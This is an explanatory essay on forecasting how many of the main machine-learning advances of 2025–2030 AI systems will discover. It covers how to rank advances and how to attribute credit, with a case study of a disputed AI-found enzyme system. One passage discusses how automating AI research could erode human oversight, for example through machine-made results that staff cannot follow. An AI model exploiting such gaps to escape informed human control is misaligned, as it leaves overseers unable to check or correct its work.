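# How many of the main machine-learning advances of 2025–2030 will AI systems discover, and how to forecast it

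## The question and the first forecast

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train a model on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Almost everything people now call AI uses it. An advance in the field is a new method, finding or system that changes how engineers build models or what the models can do. For most of the field's history, human researchers made these advances, using computers as tools. In the 2020s AI systems began to write code, run experiments and suggest hypotheses, and forecasters started to ask how much of the field's progress these systems would produce.

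In October 2024 Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, asked forecasters how many of "the 10 most important advancements in machine learning or artificial intelligence ..." would be discovered by an AI system (Metaculus, *How many of the 10 most important advancements in machine learning*, 2024). Their middle estimate was just under four.

### How AI research proceeds

What an AI system would have to do to be counted depends on how the research works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into four stages: finding and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

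For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model would learn faster if its training began with easy texts and moved on to hard ones. The idea stage includes both this hunch and the decision to work on it for a month instead of pursuing one of twenty other ideas. To design the experiment, the researcher writes the training code, sorts the texts by difficulty and sets up a comparison in which an identical model reads the same texts in random order. Running the experiment means training both models and watching for crashes. In the analysis, the researcher checks whether the gap between the two models is larger than the chance variation between runs, and whether it comes from the ordering or from some accident in the sorting.

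If the effect survives, the researcher tries it on larger models, because a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. Chan and colleagues treat this as part of running experiments, and it is often the hardest part. Engineers have to spread the work across many machines, and they step in by hand, guided by rules of thumb, when a large training run starts to go wrong. Few ideas get that far. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that the field's past successes took many smaller intermediate results, along with wrong directions and dead ends.

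Automated AI research means AI systems doing part or all of this work. A team might use a model only to suggest hypotheses, or hand the whole sequence to a group of artificial researchers. The task share is the fraction of research work, such as code written or experiments run, that AI systems carry out. The discovery share is the fraction of the ten most important advances that judges credit to AI systems. The two can differ. In the invented example, an AI system could write all the code, run every experiment and draw every graph, and many people would still credit the discovery to the researcher who had the idea.

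### Why the answer matters

When AI systems improve AI software, the result is a more capable model that can find further improvements. A company with enough computing power could run many copies of an automated researcher around the clock. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. The speed-up is limited because experiments use computing power, which extra researchers do not supply, and because companies need time to fit new tools into their work. Chan and colleagues still expect at least some speed-up.

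The count out of ten is only a rough measure of that loop. If big advances depend on many small results and failed attempts, AI systems that only speed up that work will make the big advances come sooner, even if a human has the decisive idea every time. The field could therefore move much faster even with a count of zero. A high count would be harder to reconcile with research carrying on as before, because it would mean that AI systems had taken over the stage that the rest depends on.

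It would also bear on oversight, which for Chan and colleagues means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They worry about the gap between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap in several ways. Machine-made results might use mathematics that no one on the staff can follow, and researchers who no longer handle the experiments may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. Companies might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people. There are effects in the other direction: AI systems leave extensive logs, a company can monitor them continuously as it could never monitor its staff, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on checking. (They could equally spend it on building stronger models, as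 Chan and colleagues concede.)

Who comes up with the ideas matters more for this than who writes the code, because a person who thought of a method usually knows why it should work. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* argues for joint research by people and AI systems partly because it would be more transparent and easier to steer than AI systems improving themselves alone.

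### The numbers from November 2024

Metaculus opened the question on 30 October 2024 and closed it on 21 November. In that time, 19 people made forecasts. Metaculus scheduled the resolution, its ruling on the answer, for 31 December 2029.

On a question with a numerical answer, each forecaster gives a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each value is. Metaculus combines these curves into a community prediction, which according to Metaculus' *FAQ* is based on the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The combined curve here has a median of 3.84, so half of the probability lies below that value. A quarter lies below the lower quartile, 1.35, and a quarter lies above the upper quartile, 7.74. The true count must be a whole number, so a median of 3.84 means roughly even odds that it reaches four.

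The distance between the quartiles, 6.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, is more informative than the median. Spreading the probability evenly over the scale would put the quartiles at 2.5 and 7.5, only 5 points apart. (Equal odds on each of the eleven whole numbers would put them at 2 and 8, which is still narrower.) The forecasters' distribution is wider because its probability is concentrated towards the ends. The lowest 1.35 points of the scale hold a quarter of the probability and the highest 2.26 points hold another, while the quarter just above the median is spread over 3.9 points. As a group, the forecasters thought AI systems were more likely, point for point, to discover hardly any or nearly all of the ten advances than five or six.

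One explanation is that individual forecasters were unsure in this way. Each may have reasoned that AI systems would either become good at research before 2030 and dominate it, or fail to and contribute little. Another is that the forecasters disagreed with each other. For example, if ten people were certain the answer was 1 and nine were certain it was 8, averaging their curves would give quartiles of 1 and 8, even though nobody was uncertain.

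Disagreement of that kind is easy to find among people who forecast AI. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for thirty forecasts about 2027 and 2030, each as a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) found the ranges far too narrow. On a question about programming contests, they were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of the readers could be right. Pooling confident but conflicting guesses like these can produce a forecast that looks cautious.

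How to interpret the width also depends on how Metaculus pooled the forecasts. Averaging the curves preserves a split between two camps. Taking their median point by point would have erased the smaller camp in the illustration and left a sharp peak at 1, so under that method a wide result could only come from forecasters who were themselves unsure. The FAQ's general description doesn't make clear which method produced 1.35 and 7.74. Without the 19 separate curves, no one can tell how much of the width came from individual uncertainty and how much from disagreement between forecasters, though both probably contributed.

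Nineteen forecasters is also a small crowd. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a common worry about how far to trust a community median produced by so few people. Metaculus itself says that individual errors cancel out only if the forecasters do not all lean the same way. The question also closed before 2025 began, so none of the 19 could revise a forecast in response to events in the period it covers. Their forecasts are a starting point that reflects opinion in November 2024.

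### What the wording leaves open

A Metaculus administrator resolves each question by its resolution criteria, the written conditions that define what counts. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. The record of this question includes the wording, dates and forecasts but no criteria, and none have turned up elsewhere, so a forecaster has to guess at least three things.

The period is unclear. "2025-2030" covers six calendar years, but the question is scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2029, which would leave out 2030. A companion question suggests that this date is a mistake. Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024) opened and closed on the same days as this one and has the same scheduled resolution date, yet it concerns habits "in the year 2030". Metaculus also warns that such dates are often guesses and are not binding.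 The better reading therefore includes 2030. This matters because if AI systems do more of the research each year, 2030 will contribute more than a sixth of their discoveries.

The wording also doesn't specify who ranks the advances. Metaculus tells question writers to stick to objective facts that are "not a matter of opinion". In its example, "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question, and one about the country's score in a named report for a named year is a good one. "Most important" is much closer to the poor question, because a panel of experts, a count of citations and a measurement of performance gains could easily produce three different lists of ten.

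The phrase "discovered by an AI system" is the most consequential ambiguity in the question, because how a judge reads it can move the answer across nearly the whole scale. Suppose two judges agree on the ten advances, and agree that AI systems wrote most of the code for nine of them and came up with the central idea for two. If one judge asks who had the idea and the other asks whether an AI system did most of the work, the first will answer two and the second nine. That difference of seven is larger than the gap between the community's quartiles.

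The forecast may also be wide because some of the 19 forecasters expected the same future but interpreted the question differently. Metaculus had this problem when it asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" without defining the word. Researchers used it in different senses, so the administrators could not settle on an answer. Metaculus now rules such questions "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. No one receives a score in either case. Unless Metaculus publishes criteria for the ten advances, this question could realistically be annulled, and anyone who wants to use it for forecasting has to supply the missing rules first.

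### Earlier questions about algorithms that AI systems invent

A year earlier, the consultancy Arb Research had taken a different approach to the same subject in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list that Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Metaculus later based its own series, *Future of AI* (2024), on the list. Two of the questions concern learning algorithms, the procedures by which a model improves from data, and Arb rates both as medium importance.

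One entry is whether, by 2026 or by 2029, a leading lab will do a training run at least ten times larger than GPT-4's using a learning algorithm that an AI model invented. The list counts a lab as leading if, within the past two years, it did a training run at least a hundredth as large as the largest anyone had done by then. The other entry is whether algorithms invented by AIs will be "standard at top labs" by 2031, 2035 or 2040.

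These dates imply that a single use at large scale comes first and general adoption follows some years later, with the earliest date for general adoption just after the Metaculus period ends. The wording also avoids some of the trouble with a top ten, because nobody has to rank the advances. Engineers do not commit a very large training run to an algorithm they think useless, so the size of the run serves as a proxy for importance, and a lab's own records could show whether the run took place. The wording still leaves the problem of credit, since "invented by an AI model" needs a test just as much as "discovered by an AI system" does. For questions that depend on judgement, the list proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would rule on answers no published source can settle. However, the two entries on learning algorithms do not mention the council or define invention.

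The two sets of questions can also have different answers. A lab might train an enormous model with a machine-invented algorithm that cuts the cost by 3%, which would satisfy Arb Research's wording but fall far short of a list of the ten most important advances. An AI system might also discover something that belongs near the top of that list but isn't a learning algorithm, such as a new network design or an explanation of why large models fail in a particular way. Arb Research's entries test whether machine inventions are used in practice, while the Metaculus count also requires someone to judge how important each invention was compared with everything people discovered in the same years.

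## Choosing the ten most important advances

To settle the Metaculus question, a judge must list ten advances before deciding who discovered them. The judge could make the list in at least four ways: ask experts, count citations, check which methods the leading models use, or measure how much computing power each method saves. These approaches favor different kinds of work, and AI systems find some kinds easier than others, so the choice of approach can raise or lower the share of advances credited to AI.

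### Experts and citations

A panel of experts can compare advances that have no common unit, such as a new network design and an explanation of why models fail, but experts disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.546 between the two committees' quality scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found no correlation between the accepted papers' scores and their eventual impact, measured by citations, and a correlation of only 0.22 for the rejected papers.

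A panel looking back from 2031 would have an easier job than those reviewers, who were judging papers that nobody had used yet. But its members would still most easily remember advances with a name, a famous paper and a story about someone's insight. That probably favours human discoverers over a system that found a good method by trying thousands of variants.

Citations show how often other researchers draw on a piece of work. In 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the most-cited papers published since 2000 by their median citation count across five databases, Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A 2016 paper on residual networks, a design that lets engineers train very deep networks, came first. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came seventh, according to the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists*.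 Counts vary widely between databases. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* gives the top paper between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database. It also notes that the list consists mostly of methods and software and omits mRNA vaccines and CRISPR.

Citations are a better measure of importance in machine learning than in most fields, because so much of the field's work is on methods. But they take years to build up, and a method that a company never publishes gets none. If AI systems make a growing share of discoveries towards 2030, a citation count taken soon afterwards will understate that share.

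### Adoption and compute saved

Ranking methods by how many of the leading models use them avoids some of this. Like the very large training run in Arb Research's question, adoption shows that a company was willing to spend money on the method. But it doesn't measure how much the method matters, so a small adjustment that every model uses would tie with the transformer. Many such adjustments are easy to test one at a time, which suits AI systems, so this ranking probably raises the discovery share.

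The fourth method uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement in four steps:

1. Train a model without the improvement, using an amount of compute C, and measure its performance.
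2. Measure the performance of a model with the improvement, also trained with C.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the improved model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that with 100 units of compute, the old method produces a model that answers 60% of test questions and the new method produces one that answers 70%. If the old method needs 500 units to reach 70%, the gain is 500/100, or 5.

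The result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences between answers. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. The measure also misses improvements that save something other than arithmetic. For instance, FlashAttention speeds up training by moving data around the chip more efficiently, without changing the number of operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that research on model design was mainly valuable in this way, because it let engineers use more compute without the training run breaking down.

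Patel and Han also found that better data mattered more than better models, at least at small scale. They trained models with every combination of old and new public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, and newer model designs a gain of 3.7. Much of the data work consisted of filtering web pages and checking whether the resulting model improved. They credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could do this by trial and error. Ranking advances by compute saved would therefore favour AI systems more if the ranking included data work than if it covered only model designs.

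### How few advances account for the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break down the efficiency gains in language models from 2012 to 2023 into individual advances. They switched components of a small transformer on and off, and they trained transformers and LSTMs (the older design that transformers replaced) at a range of sizes to see how the difference between them changed with size.

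Most components were worth less than a factor of two. The transformer was different because its advantage grows with compute. Some of a language model's prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. In these experiments, ten times more compute cut the rest of the error by about 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. Over many factors of ten, this difference compounds into a very large gap.

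Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 (training on more data relative to the size of the model) for 3.7, and everything else they included for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, we compare them by doublings. The transformer supplies about 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, or 72%, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together supply 88%. But on small training budgets, all the innovations together, including rough estimates for better data, give a gain of less than 100-fold.

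The total is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the results were extrapolated to budgets about 100,000 times larger. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI called the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper "heroic". When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful way of varying it gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. In both versions, the same two changes account for most of the gain, so the concentration is better supported than its exact size.

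This is a problem for a question that counts ten advances, because a discovery share gives each one equal weight. If progress in 2025–2030 is distributed the same way, AI systems could discover eight of the ten and be responsible for about an eighth of the progress, or discover two and be responsible for nearly all of it. The last few places on the list would also go to advances of nearly the same size, so small differences in judgement would decide which ones get in.

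### A list for 2017–2024

The years 2017–2024 show how much the choice of method matters. The first column below is one list that a panel could reasonably defend. The second shows which entries would remain if advances were ranked by their largest compute-equivalent gain on any test, using the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues and of Davidson and colleagues. The third shows which would remain if advances were ranked by use as a component or training stage of leading language models. The third column is a judgement because no one has published a complete count.

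| A panel's ten | By largest compute saving | By use in leading language models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Stays: 352 | Stays |
| Mixture of experts (2017): only part of the network works on each word | Out: about 2 | Stays |
| Pretraining on unlabelled text, then adapting the model (2018) | Out: no estimate | Stays |
| Scaling laws (2020): formulas that predict performance from model size, data and compute | Out: no separate gain | Out |
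| Few-shot prompting (2020): putting solved examples in the request | Stays: over 26 | Out |
| Diffusion models (2020): image generators that learn to remove noise | Out: no estimate | Out |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020): prediction of protein shapes | Out: no estimate | Out |
| Learning from human feedback (2017–2022) | Stays: over 3,900 | Stays |
| Chain of thought (2022): asking the model to work step by step | Out: over 9 | Out |
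| Reasoning models (2024): training a model to think at length before answering | Stays: about 10 | Stays |

Only the transformer, learning from human feedback and reasoning models stay on the list under both the compute ranking and the adoption ranking. Six entries drop out under the compute ranking and five under the adoption ranking.

Ranking advances by compute saved can give odd results. Many researchers would put scaling laws near the top, because they led companies to believe that larger models were worth the money. Yet the Chinchilla gain of 3.7 comes from correcting the first scaling-law paper, which recommended too little data, so the credit goes to the correction.

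Under the compute ranking, narrower techniques would fill the six open places. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text, combined with a majority vote over many answers, scores over 2,000 on two mathematics tests. Looking up similar passages while predicting text scores over 43 on one dataset, and having a second model choose the best of 100 answers scores over 26. The next three are tools such as calculators and search engines, agents that divide a task among copies of a model, and small models that learn from a larger model's explanations. Most of these figures are lower bounds from a favourable test, so the order is approximate. Few experts would accept this list, which is a good reason not to use the largest gain as the only criterion.

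Ranking by adoption would add components that most users have never heard of. Reasonable choices are rotary encodings (which encode each word's position), a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range, a new activation function, FlashAttention and automatic filters for training data. An automated search could plausibly find changes of this kind, so ranking by adoption should give a higher count of AI discoveries for 2025–2030 than asking a panel to name the period's great ideas.

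### One advance or five

Reasoning models are one entry in the table, but they could be counted as five. Engineers had to get models to write out intermediate steps, train them by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), find enough problems with checkable answers, develop ways to check the steps, and let models use more compute on hard questions.

Suppose AI systems had discovered two of these five parts. Listing reasoning models as one entry would add zero or one to the count of AI discoveries, depending on the attribution rule. Listing the five parts separately would add two and push four other advances off the list.

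Measuring the gain from each component doesn't settle how finely to divide the advances, because the gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the components they tested, they got a factor of 21.7, but the components together gave only 7.9. A practical rule would be to list an advance separately if engineers used it by itself before they used the rest. By that rule, chain of thought and reasoning models are separate entries, since people were asking models to think step by step two years before the first reasoning models. Choosing a rule early matters more than which rule is chosen, because a judge who divides the entries after seeing who discovered what can produce almost any count.

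### Late recognition and secret methods

Recognition lag is the time between an advance and general agreement that it was important. The transformer's lag had a technical cause. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with the training budget, from a factor of about 8 in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments to about 77 at 2017 budgets and hundreds at 2023 budgets. They warn that a method could look worse than its rivals on small models but perform better on large ones. This could also limit what AI systems discover, because a system that tests thousands of ideas on tiny models may discard an advance as important as the transformer.

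A list drawn up at the end of 2030 would therefore miss some of the advances of 2029 and 2030. AI systems may well discover the most in those years, so the count could be too low. Drawing up the list in 2032 or 2033 would help, but forecasters would have to wait longer for their scores.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Patel and Han could test only published methods. Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained model into a reasoning model, and Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough public information about its compute to estimate how fast it is improving. So the compute ranking is weakest for post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

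Companies have the strongest AI systems and the most reason to keep quiet about what those systems find. A ranking of public work could therefore leave out many machine discoveries, or credit them to an outside team that worked out the same method later. It could also count too many, because a company can announce that its model discovered something important without saying what it was. Companies could help by depositing dated, sealed descriptions of their main methods for judges to open when the period ends. Without such a record, judges should at least state that the list covers only published advances.

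### Proofs in optimization and learning theory

The question covers "machine learning or artificial intelligence", and AI systems have recently produced many important results just outside those fields. The best test case is linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a quantity such as profit within limits on things such as labour and steel. The limits enclose a many-sided shape, and the simplex method, the classic algorithm, moves along its edges from corner to corner.

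On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The other is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the length of the numbers in the problem. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds a third result, a fast way to find the best strategy in certain games of chance. Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but it did not settle the conjecture.

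These results would belong on a list of advances in mathematics. To count as machine-learning advances, they would have to change how engineers build models or what the models can do, and so far they haven't. Engineers don't train neural networks with the simplex method. Huiberts considers the Hirsch result of limited practical relevance even for linear programming, because working simplex software uses tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover and the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. The new algorithm might qualify later if someone finds a version that speeds up training.

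A model able to solve such problems is itself a major advance in AI, but then the entry on the list is the model, or the training method behind it. A judge still has to ask who discovered that method, because the theorem doesn't show that an AI system invented it.

Learning theory comes closer to qualifying, since it is the mathematics of how well a model will do on cases it has not seen. *The sky is supernatural* (Thompson, 2025) lists an open problem in statistical learning theory that GPT-5.2 solved in December 2025. The result is eligible because its subject is clearly machine learning, but it would also have to be one of the ten most important advances in six years, and a theorem that doesn't change how engineers work is unlikely to be.

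How strictly a judge applies this test could matter a great deal, because there are so many results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of papers produced by an internal OpenAI model, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science as of 7 October 2026. Several are close to machine learning, including one on how much memory and data a regression problem requires and one on multiplying matrices, the main operation in training a neural network. Earlier matrix multiplication algorithms of that type were faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses. A judge who admits theory because of its subject could fill several of the ten places with machine discoveries, while one who requires a change in practice might admit none.

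### How a panel could do the ranking

None of the measurements is good enough to produce the list by itself, so someone has to use judgement. Forecasting sites have had trouble with questions that depend on judgement. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* asked whether there would be "significant progress" on a test of language understanding. It attracted 72 forecasters and was resolved as "Ambiguous".

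*AI safety forecasting questions* suggests one remedy, a resolution council, though it works only if the members are willing to put in the effort. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber proposed filling such a council with researchers who have technical expertise in AI.

To choose the ten advances, a council would first fix the period, the boundary of the field and the rule for splitting entries. It could then collect candidates from all four methods, so that members at least consider components with few citations and findings with no compute-equivalent gain. Members would rank the candidates separately before discussing them. Given how far the two NeurIPS committees disagreed, it would be worth having two panels do this independently and publishing the count from each list, so that forecasters can see if, for example, one list includes three machine discoveries and the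 other six.

The council should also rank the advances before it learns who made them. A judge who knows that an AI system found a method may rate it higher because that is remarkable, or lower out of distrust. There is some evidence for distrust in research Thompson cites, where people preferred AI-written content until they found out where it came from. That research concerns content such as writing and music, and experts judging a training method may behave differently. Ranking first also makes it harder for a judge with strong views about AI to skew the list on purpose. Staff could remove names and origins from the descriptions, and a separate group could apply the attribution rule after the council publishes its ten.

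Blinding won't work perfectly, because experts will already know the history of the most famous advances. The council could ask members to mark the candidates whose origin they knew, then check whether members who knew that a machine had made a discovery ranked it differently from members who didn't. Blinding would help most near the bottom of the list, where the candidates are less famous and the choices are closest.

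## Deciding whether an AI system made the discovery

Once a council has published its ten advances, a separate group has to decide who discovered each one. Most advances have several contributors, so the group needs to know who did which part of the work and which parts count as discovery.

### Six steps and three rules

Six steps work better for this than Chan and colleagues' four stages of research, which put choosing a problem and having an idea in the same stage. The example is again the researcher who suspects that a language model learns faster if it is trained on easy texts first.

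1. Choosing the problem: deciding to work on the cost of training.
2. Having the idea: suspecting that the order of the texts matters.
3. Designing the test: planning a comparison with texts in random order.
4. Running it: training both models.
5. Verifying the result: checking that the gap does not come from chance or an error.
6. Seeing that it matters: realising that the effect is worth trying on a much larger model.

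An attribution rule is a test for whether an advance counts as discovered by an AI system. Three rules cover most of what people mean by the phrase:

- Strict rule: an AI system does all six steps after a general instruction.
- Middle rule: an AI system supplies the decisive idea, whoever does the rest.
- Lenient rule: the advance would not have come when it did without AI, whoever had the idea.

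Each rule needs a precise cutoff. A general instruction names a goal or a field, such as "make training cheaper", but not a method, such as "try sorting the texts by difficulty". The decisive idea is the part that competent teams in the field lacked and that would let them do the rest by known methods. The lenient rule needs a minimum delay, perhaps six months, to exclude AI systems that only saved someone a few hours of debugging. Even with that minimum, the rule could cover nearly every advance of the late 2020s if AI systems write most of the field's code.

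Any advance that passes the strict rule also passes the middle one, but an advance can pass the middle rule and fail the lenient one. For example, if an AI system has an idea in March and people working without AI have the same idea in May, the AI system supplied the idea but hardly changed when the advance came.

### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for how independently an AI system works. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, describes three stages. AI systems first assist with specific tasks, then develop and evaluate their own hypotheses, and finally ask their own questions and run their own experiments without human involvement. An advance made with a first-stage system could meet the lenient rule, because a good assistant can bring a result forward by years. The middle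 rule roughly corresponds to the second stage and the strict rule to the third.

The Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano set in 2016, calls for an AI system that makes a Nobel-worthy discovery "fully or highly autonomously". "Highly" leaves some room for human help. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* gives a more exact test, under which people may set the broad field and provide access to equipment but may not supply the central idea, and the AI system must drive the work from hypothesis to paper. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improved on a 56-year-old algorithm, falls just short of this test because people chose its problem.

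The definition of "AI system" can itself limit which discoveries count. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), a questionnaire published four days after the Metaculus question closed, defines an AI system as one that can take any action, such as running programs or searching the internet, as long as it receives no human input. A forecaster with this definition in mind would have expected a much lower count than one using the lenient rule.

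Most of these scales rate systems, but the judges have to rate discoveries, and the same system may work alone on one project and follow detailed instructions on another. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that links each stage of research to levels of AI autonomy. For each advance, judges could record the AI's level of autonomy at each stage and then apply the three rules.

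### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

A recent argument in biology shows how hard that grid can be to fill in. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the model had "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART is not a machine-learning advance, but an advance in that field could easily cause the same argument.

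Human researchers chose the problem, picking reverse transcriptases as a test case and giving the agents a single brief to find new systems of this kind in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report). According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, the agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, with one agent planning and running each task while another reviewed it. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

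ART came from a side investigation in this search. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had a similar array and looked for earlier papers on it.

After that, people did more of the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report describes a second phase, in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and found that an infecting virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious than the announcement and wrote that the system was found "mostly, though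 not entirely, by Claude".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, when it came across them in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. It had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this unpublished work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about such systems.

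Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If this is right, the Copenhagen results did not reach the agents through training or through Anthropic's biologists reading private chats. Those biologists may still have known already, as Shipman and others did, that this was a promising place to look.

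Mestre later took a similar position. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarises his interviews with CNN, in which he called the two results "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. No outsider can yet compare his unpublished evidence with Anthropic's.

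Yoon and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the agent noticed the repeats itself: the session transcript and a set of signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Both help explain how the agent spotted the pattern once it was looking at the right stretch of DNA, but neither shows what the people who wrote the brief already knew.

On this evidence, ART fails the strict rule because people did the laboratory work and directed part of the analysis. Anthropic could reply that the discovery was complete when the agent filed its report, but the brief had already named the enzyme family and the database. ART passes the middle rule unless someone shows that a person told the agents to look for repeats. If Mestre is right that another team already knew about the repeats, ART probably fails the lenient rule. That is uncertain, though, because the other team was also using Claude,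 and a finding that nobody has published has arguably not "come" yet.

### Discoverer or instrument

One argument for crediting AI systems is how the agent found the repeats. Yoon and colleagues observe that ordinary software for searching DNA databases looks only for features that its programmers chose in advance. Their agent, unlike a microscope, picked out an oddity that, by their account, nobody had specified. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the shift is real, because an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. Other projects have drawn similar reactions. In Biohub's *AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly*, a protein scientist named Pak describes one group of AI agents' plan as "quite creative".

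The strongest argument for crediting an AI system with a discovery is that people get credit in similar circumstances. A doctoral student often works on a problem that a supervisor chose, using the laboratory's equipment and plenty of advice. If the student notices something that everyone else had missed, colleagues say the student discovered it. It would be odd to apply a harsher standard to an AI system that did the same thing.

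The opposing case is that the expertise lies with the people who set up the search and interpret its output. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that these systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article reporting the view that AI systems are tools, like microscopes and supercomputers, and that new knowledge usually comes from people collaborating with many such tools. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that AI systems have access to the world only through data, which will make it hard for them to generate fresh questions.

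Defenders of the instrument view can also reply that a student, unlike an AI system, understands the finding, can defend it and is responsible if it is wrong. Even Ross King, an organiser of the Nobel Turing Challenge who is almost certain that AI systems will become good enough to win Nobel prizes, says that a language model "doesn't even know what it's doing is science". That may be a good reason not to give a model a prize, but the judges only need to establish who did what, and they can do that without deciding whether the system understood the finding.

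The Nobel prizes are a weak precedent. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, but the committee could not have chosen the program itself, because only living people and organisations are eligible.

Lucas Harrington, the biologist whose criticism of the announcement spread most widely, objected instead that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. He also wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI system discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism. So Harrington accepts that a machine could make a discovery, but thinks this one was too small. His objection hardly applies to a top-ten list, because the council has already judged every entry important. Finkelstein and Mestre's concern about hidden human direction still applies,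 and only evidence about the particular case can settle it.

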